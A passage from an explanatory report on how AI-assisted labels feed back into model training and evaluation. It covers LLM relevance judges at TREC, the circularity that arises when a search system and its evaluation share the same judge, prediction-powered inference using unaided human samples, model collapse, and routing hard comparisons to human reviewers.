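BLEU can also penalize better translations when no machine helped write the references. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained a model to make machine translations sound more natural. People rated its output higher in every case, but BLEU scores fell on test sets where the source was the original text and the reference was a translation of it. Part of Amazon's result may therefore come from comparing translations with a single reference, regardless of whether a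 machine helped write it.

Using post-edits for both training and testing can hide the old system's influence. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to imitate post-edits made it more likely to produce the original machine drafts, although it was not trained on them. If the test references are post-edits of the same system's drafts, the model will score higher for some of the patterns it picked up from that system.

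### Relevance labels for search

To compare search systems, assessors judge how well the passages that the systems return answer a set of queries. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST organizes, has used this method for over three decades. For its 2024 competition, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of producing the labels:

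- For 27 queries, assessors judged the passages unaided.
- For 29 queries, they judged only passages that UMBRELA, a labelling tool based on GPT-4o, had not graded irrelevant. They did not see its grades.
- For 30 queries, they judged a similarly filtered set but also saw UMBRELA's grades, which they could change.
- UMBRELA labelled all 301 queries by itself.

The assessors who saw the grades changed many of them. For example, they lowered 182 passages from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant" and raised 75 from "related" to "perfectly relevant".

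Kendall's τ measures how closely two sets of labels agree about which systems are better. It is the share of pairs of systems that both sets rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On individual queries, the average τ between UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' was 0.55 when assessors worked unaided, 0.62 when UMBRELA had filtered the passages, and 0.72 when they also saw its grades. This suggests that the grades influenced the assessors, but each method used different queries, so the queries may explain some of the difference.

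After the researchers averaged each system's scores over all the queries, τ was between 0.87 and 0.89 with all three methods. An overall ranking can therefore hide a change in the labels that is visible on individual queries.

### Can a language model replace the assessors?

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace unaided assessors for ranking systems, because rankings of 77 entries based on its labels and on the assessors' labels had a τ of 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the score used. They also found no obvious benefit from having people review its labels. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, but a judge that is equally lenient toward every system can still rank them correctly.

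Later results also support the idea that rankings can agree when labels don't. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, found that Jev, the commercial labelling model, matched the reference grade exactly on only 53–65% of items in four collections. On the two collections with expert labels, its rankings of search systems correlated with the experts' rankings at τ = 0.90–0.93.

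Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that the same two of 46 systems ranked highest whether assessors or a group of language models did the labeling. But both judged a passage by how many subtopics of the query it covered, using a list of subtopics that GPT-4.1 had drafted and people had reviewed and edited. Some of the agreement may come from using the same list.

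Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the conclusion from the 2024 competition. They found that τ fell to 0.51 among the 20 systems that assessors rated highest, so UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about 24% of the pairs differently. The system that UMBRELA ranked first would have come fifth under the assessors' labels. The labels agreed least among the top systems, which matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

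The high overall τ doesn't contradict this. Clarke and Dietz analysed 75 systems, which form 2,775 pairs, but only 190 of those are within the top 20. If a set of labels put the top 20 in random order and got every other pair right, τ would still be about 0.93. If it reversed only the top five, τ would be above 0.99. In most pairs, one system is clearly better, so a rough judge can rank them correctly.

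UMBRELA may not be the only cause of the low agreement among the best systems. These systems were close in quality, and the comparison used only 27 queries. Choosing the top 20 by the assessors' scores also favours systems that happened to do well with those assessors. A second group of assessors would probably have ranked them somewhat differently too, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not have the budget to test this.

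Their examples also show that the assessors were sometimes wrong. For a query about why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA graded it irrelevant, and the researchers agreed.

### When the search system uses the same judge

The critics' main concern is *circularity*, which arises when a search system and its evaluation use the same model to decide what is relevant. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to letting BM25, a standard word-matching formula, define the correct answers. If BM25's top ten results counted as relevant by definition, it would get a perfect score however poor they were.

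A team from Clarke's university had deliberately entered such a system in the 2024 competition. The system collected passages from 15 other searches and used GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, to choose the best ones. It ranked fifth based on UMBRELA's judgments and 28th based on the assessors' judgments.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. This consistently improved the systems' scores on the assessors' labels, so UMBRELA's judgments were useful for search. But twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68–0.72 on the assessors' labels. Among the top 60 systems, τ fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means the two sets of labels put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Some of this drop would be expected even without bias, because systems that share a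 final step are more alike and harder to rank.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with eight models that reorder search results. When used as judges, each tended to give its highest scores to its own results and those of related models. For example, RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and a larger related model second, while the larger model did the reverse. Yet RankLLaMA-7B's rankings of the systems entered in TREC's 2019 and 2020 competitions had a τ of 0.88–0.89 with the assessors' rankings. A model can therefore pass the usual test of agreement and still be unable to compare its own results fairly with another model's.

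A model used as a judge can also give high scores to systems that use other models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, took the first 100 results for each query and used human labels to put them in the best possible order. On the 2019 queries, this ordering scored 0.89 by the human labels, while seven search systems based on language models scored 0.67–0.75. By Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the human-based ordering scored 0.86 and all seven systems scored higher, up to 0.95, although only one of them used a Gemini model. The comparison by human labels is circular too, because an ordering based on those labels is bound to do well when they score it. The results show that people and language models disagree strongly about what is relevant, but not which of them is right.

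Fernandes and Pereira's results show why it matters who wrote the reference labels. When Jev reordered search results, the score rose by 90% on a collection that a language model had labelled, but by only 13% on one that experts had labelled. The labels may explain little of this difference, because the first collection also contained short web passages and the second long legal documents, and Jev reordered 1,000 results per query in the first but only 100 in the second. Even so, the 90% gain is not evidence that people would find the results that much better.

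The two sides disagree partly about which systems a test will have to compare. In 2024, few entries used the kind of model that evaluated them, so high agreement on those entries is weak evidence about later systems built around the same judge. The 2025 results are more reassuring, because both top systems used language models heavily and still came first under the assessors' labels. But those results cover only 22 queries, and several models are harder to match than a single known judge.

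Even labels from assessors who saw no model suggestions can favour the systems that helped to build the test, because assessors usually judge only passages that those systems returned. Meng and colleagues tested a newer family of models, Rank1, on old TREC collections and found that assessors had never judged 12–29% of its top ten results. Standard scoring counts unjudged passages as irrelevant, so Rank1's scores may be too low.

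### Choosing questions that a model gets wrong

Some tests include only questions that existing models fail. Such a test also depends on a particular model, but it lowers that model's score instead of raising it.

Suppose annotators label 1,000 items without seeing any suggestions, and the developer keeps only the 200 that model A gets wrong. A now scores zero, although it was right on 80% of the original 1,000. Model B, whose errors are independent of A's, still scores 85%. Model C, which shares half of A's mistakes, scores 50%, down from 80% on the full set. This selection penalizes A and models that share its errors, whereas assisted labels favour them.

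Selection also concentrates labeling errors, because a correct answer from A counts as a failure when the label is wrong. If 2% of the original labels were wrong at random, about 7.5% of the labels on the selected items would be wrong.

Combining the two practices can make the labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose the developer instead selects A's failures using the assisted labels from the first example. Only the 6% of items on which annotators corrected A remain, and all of their labels are right. The 14% with wrong labels drop out because A appears to have answered them correctly. Someone checking this test would find no mistakes, but the wrong labels would still be in the full dataset and could train the next model.

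## What keeps the loop tied to human judgment

Suppose a developer has 10,000 confirmed verdicts like the one on the dense bread. She can filter them, reweight them or have several other models vote on them, but she can't learn from the verdicts alone what the annotators would have chosen unaided. Voting helps only where the models' errors differ, and the label-free check for shared errors misses mistakes that both models make consistently. To recover the annotators' own judgment, she needs information that didn't come from the model.

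### A random sample of unaided labels

The most direct measure is to have annotators label a random share of every batch without seeing any suggestions. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose the same measure for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Their example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and the cases this prevents would look like false alarms in a new score's training data. To avoid this, the hospital would not calculate scores for a random group of women, would treat them by ordinary best practice, and would train the next score on that group.

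These women lose the benefit of the score, but too small a group would make the next score inaccurate for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss can grow as slowly as the population to the power 2/3. With eight times as many people, the total loss would then be about four times as large, or half as much per person. Labelling projects lose less, since an unaided label takes only some extra annotator time and perhaps sacrifices some accuracy.

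The sample shows how far the model has drifted from the annotators, and it can also correct the labels on the remaining items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method for doing this. For an average, the formula is

estimate = average model label on the rest + average of (unaided label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a judge model labels 10,000 pairs of answers, and annotators also label a random 400 of them unaided. In the sample, the judge prefers the longer answer in 244 pairs (61%) and the annotators in 208 (52%), so the judge's rate is 9 points too high. On the other 9,600 pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 62% of the time. Subtracting the 9 points gives an estimate that annotators would prefer the longer answer in 53% of those pairs.

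If the judge and the annotators disagree on 60 of the 400 pairs, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of 3.8 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, and it would take about 660 human labels to reach 3.8 points without the judge. Treating the judge's 9,600 labels as correct would give a wrong estimate of 62%, with a margin of only 1 point.

Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. For yes-or-no labels split about evenly, this happens when the model and the annotators disagree on more than about a quarter of items. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solve this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight chosen from the data. With a weight of 0.7, the estimate in the example is 0.7 × 62 + (52 − 0.7 × 61) = 52.7%, with a margin of 3.5 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*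 (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the model is biased.

Correcting an average doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, but a more general version of the method applies the same correction to the training loss, so the next model benefits from it too. Using a small sample of unaided labels this way can be much more efficient than mixing them into the training set. In the simple loop with an adoption weight of 0.9 and a learning error of 3 points, replacing 10% of the assisted labels with unaided ones lowers the final gap from 30 points to about 16. Using the same unaided labels to correct the average of the others removes the feedback and leaves a gap of about 3 points plus sampling error.

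Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tried a correction of this kind when training on AI-generated preference labels. The correction barely changed how well the trained model predicted preferences on average, but improved predictions for the tenth of people whose preferences the model predicted worst.

### What the correction assumes

The human-labeled sample must represent the other items, and it no longer does if annotators can skip difficult pairs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance that a label is missing depends on what the label would have been, both the corrected estimate and an estimate from the human labels alone are biased.

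The model also must not have trained on the sample of unaided labels, or its errors there will look smaller than its errors elsewhere. In a test with housing prices, Song and colleagues found that this mistake made the margins of error too narrow. Developers can easily make it in a labelling project because unaided labels are also valuable training data. They can use each sample for correction first and for training afterwards, but then they need a new sample for the next round.

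People can keep repeating a model's mistakes after its suggestions stop, so the unaided labels should come from annotators who have rarely or never seen those suggestions. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions before and immediately after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. This would measure the model's influence directly without disrupting the rest of the work.

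A small sample can miss slow drift. With 400 unaided labels, the 9-point gap in the example has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so a first-round gap of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Using a single correction for all topics can also hide opposite errors on different topics, and correcting each topic separately requires more labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) starts instead from how often a judge accepts good and bad answers. In the simplest calculation of this kind, if a judge accepts 90% of good answers, 20% of bad ones, and 62% of answers overall, then (62 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 60% of the answers are good. But this calculation also needs a source for the judge's acceptance rates on good and bad answers. Those rates can differ across parts of a dataset, so the paper allows separate rates for different parts.

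### Recording which labels a model influenced

A developer can't use any of these corrections if her database stores confirmed suggestions and unaided labels the same way. A useful record would include the assisting model's version, its suggestion, and whether the annotator saw that suggestion before answering. Without this record, nobody can later tell which labels were unaided, though the record itself adds no new human judgment.

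*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests LLM judges on 54 code-quality cases, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper discloses this and warns that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with the calibrated model. Without the disclosure, readers would probably have taken all 54 labels for expert opinion.

These records also let a developer build a test set from labels that the tested model did not influence. In the earlier example, model A was wrong on 20% of items and model B on 15%, yet A scored higher on labels it had helped write. On 500 correct, unaided labels, B would score higher about 98% of the time if the two models' errors were independent. Adding more assisted labels would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The annotators also must not have seen suggestions from a model related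 to A, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

### Keeping old human labels

Research on *model collapse* is relevant to whether a project should keep its old human labels. The term usually means that generative models get worse as successive generations train on generated data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, but several studies have found that accumulating real data instead of replacing it reduces the damage.

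The simple loop helps explain why. Suppose people label the first of 21 equal-sized batches and models label the rest without review. The table shows how far the training labels end up from the human ones.

| Learning error in each round | Developer keeps only the latest batch | Developer keeps every batch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, always in the same direction | 60 points | 8 points |
| Random, typically 3 points | typically 13 points | typically 2 points |

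When the developer keeps every batch, the effect of random errors levels off at about 2.4 points, while the effect of a systematic error keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Old human labels therefore protect well against random errors but only slow the drift caused by a consistent preference for long answers. The project needs new human labels to stop that drift.

Hardt calculates how much new human data is enough to erase the first model's error, assuming that each model reproduces its training data exactly. If the developer trains only on the latest mixture of human and model data, the human share can shrink over time, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on (10% divided by the round number) meet this condition, although the error fades extremely slowly. Shares that halve every round, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%, add up to only 20%, and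 about 81% of the original error never goes away.

Other results sound much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines it as getting worse on held-out data. A model that stops improving could meet the first definition but not the second. The first definition is less relevant to a project that could never collect that many unaided labels.

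The choice of data matters as well as the amount. The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data* uses a strong labeller to label each new batch, then adds it to all the earlier verified data. Every round starts training again from the same base model, so errors don't carry over in the previous model's weights. An image experiment in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) used a pool of 32,768 original photographs, 10,000 new photographs and 10,000 generated images. A model trained on 40,000 images chosen for variety did better than the original model, and far better than one trained on 40,000 chosen at random.

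### Removing suspect labels

A project with no unaided labels might try to remove the labels that its model corrupted. Adam and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in a 2020 simulation of intensive care, in which a model's false alarms had entered the records as deaths. The first removed every new patient whom the model had flagged. The other two estimated the number of false deaths from the rise in the recorded death rate, then removed that many recorded deaths, either at random or starting with those the model was least confident about.

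Removing every flagged patient came closest to an ideal method that removed only the false deaths. Random removal worked nearly as well, and removing the least confident cases worked worse than random removal. But removing every flagged patient also improved the models' ranking of patients when there was no feedback loop, so its success may be specific to this dataset. In a labelling project, the same rule would discard most of the correct positive labels along with the wrong ones.

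Estimating the number of errors doesn't show which records are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the records list 280 deaths, of which 100 are real. Removing 180 of the listed deaths at random would restore the expected total, but about 64 of the remaining 100 would still be false. The estimate also fails if the true death rate has changed.

In 2022, Adam and colleagues tried to find individual wrong labels in data on income and credit risk, using the model's confidence and two measures of how much each example helped or harmed accuracy. All three methods did better than chance at finding randomly flipped labels in the income data, but none did better than chance at finding model-introduced errors in the credit data. A model's own errors fit the patterns it has learned, so they are harder to spot than random ones.

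Another method gave less weight to examples that pulled training away from a clean set of validation labels. It worked fairly well on the intensive-care data, probably because the clean labels supplied outside information. But when no labels were corrupted, the method slowed learning from new data.

### Estimating the model's influence from two updates

Hardt shows how to estimate a model's influence by comparing two successive updates, without needing labels made without the model's suggestions. In the simplest case, with one number to predict and no penalty in training, the influence is the change from the second update divided by the change from the first.

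Suppose the first model prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs, the second in 66% and the third in 62.8%. The changes are −4 and −3.2 points, so the influence is their ratio, 3.2/4 = 0.8. Of the second model's 66 points, 0.8 × 70 = 56 come from the first model and the other 10 don't. Retraining would therefore settle at 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50%, and the developer can move directly to that value without further rounds. With many items, the method combines the changes on all of them, and with a penalty δ it multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ.

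The 50% is the annotators' own preference only if there is no learning error. With a learning error of 3 points, the models would go from 70% to 69% and then 68.2%. The method would again give an influence of 0.8, but an end point of 65%. Retraining would settle there, 15 points above what the annotators would choose unaided.

The method also requires conditions to stay the same between the two updates. Suppose there is no learning error, but annotators come to rely on the model more, raising its influence from 0.8 to 0.85 before the second update. The third model then prefers the longer answer in 63.6% of pairs. The changes between successive models are −4 and −2.4 percentage points, so the estimated influence falls to 0.6 even though reliance has risen. If influence stays at 0.8 but new guidelines raise the annotators' own preference from 50% to 70%, the third model's figure is 66.8% and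 the estimate is −0.2, as though annotators were reacting against the model.

Hardt points out that, without further assumptions, two updates aren't enough to distinguish a change in the model's influence from a change in the outside signal. This is a serious limitation because labelling projects often revise their guidelines, recruit new annotators or receive different kinds of items. The estimate can still be an easy check if the developer also has a sample labelled without the model's suggestions to compare it with.

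### Sending comparisons to people or models

A limited number of human labels helps more if people label the comparisons that models get wrong. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and a reward model trains on those labels. People then label some of the pairs where the reward model gives GPT-4o's choice little support. The next reward model trains on repeated copies of these human labels and on the pairs where the previous reward model agreed most strongly with GPT-4o.

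Accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset. The same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. In a separate test, five rounds with no human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%. The gain therefore depended on the human labels, and the reward model's role was to find pairs where those labels would be useful.

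This kind of routing can miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model learns them too. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the pairs where the two models agree most, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. Their method also reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, without human review.

Ding and colleagues use three larger models to predict where a small model's preference labels are wrong. Suppose the small model gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred. If the larger models give it 30% on average, the comparison gets a priority score of 0.57 for human review. If they also give it 90%, the score is only 0.09. People will therefore rarely review a mistake that all the models share.

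The method also decides whose preferences to ask about, giving extra weight to people whom the current labels represent poorly and to any group the developer considers important. With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, it achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from using true labels for all of them, compared with 50–59% for the best competing method. However, the preferences came from synthetic user profiles, so the experiment doesn't show how well the larger models would predict real people's disagreements with the small one.

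An LLM judge's stated confidence can be a particularly bad guide for deciding which items to send to human experts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. When the description gave no information about a die's bias, the model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the description was informative enough for the model to predict almost perfectly, its stated confidence averaged 15.

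Lail also separates the part of a judge's uncertainty that more labels could reduce from the part that reflects real disagreement among experts. On a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, sending experts the items with the highest estimated reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the highest total uncertainty. But simply choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

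*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) treats human review both as a fallback for difficult items and as a source of new training labels. These labels over-represent difficult items, so their average can't show how far the model has drifted overall. The developer can correct for this if every item has a known chance of reaching a person. If people label half of the doubtful items and 2% of the confident ones, each label on a doubtful item should count twice and each label on a confident item 50 times. If confident items never reach a person, weighting can't reveal the model's mistakes on them.

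### When there is a better anchor than unaided judgment

Corrections that use unaided labels pull the model toward the annotators' judgments, including their mistakes. On Jain and colleagues' factual sentences, where the AI rater was more accurate than unaided people, such a correction could easily have made the labels worse. But prediction-powered inference works with any trusted reference, so an expert's verdict or a known answer can replace the unaided label. Small shares of known answers also stabilized some of the models trained on rewards they generated.

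A computer-checked proof is valid no matter which model wrote it, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. Outcomes are a reliable check only if the model hasn't changed them, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues need a group without scores even though they can observe every patient's outcome.

Expert review helps with questions that most annotators can't judge. Liu and colleagues found pairs of answers that people without specialist knowledge could not easily rank. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human preferences, annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for programming questions. But the dataset keeps only the three annotations per item that agree most, and drops items on which even those three differ widely, so it loses some of the experts' real disagreements. Experts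 should also work without suggestions if their labels are to keep the loop tied to human judgment, since even experienced radiologists and programmers accept some of a model's errors.

A project with a fixed budget can pay for both correct labels and human comparisons of AI outputs. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) analyses how to divide the money between them and finds that a mixture is best. The two can provide different information. If the user with the dense bread lets the next loaf rise for longer, the result may show whether answer A was right about the cause, but not whether the user would rather have read two sentences or a list of nine causes.
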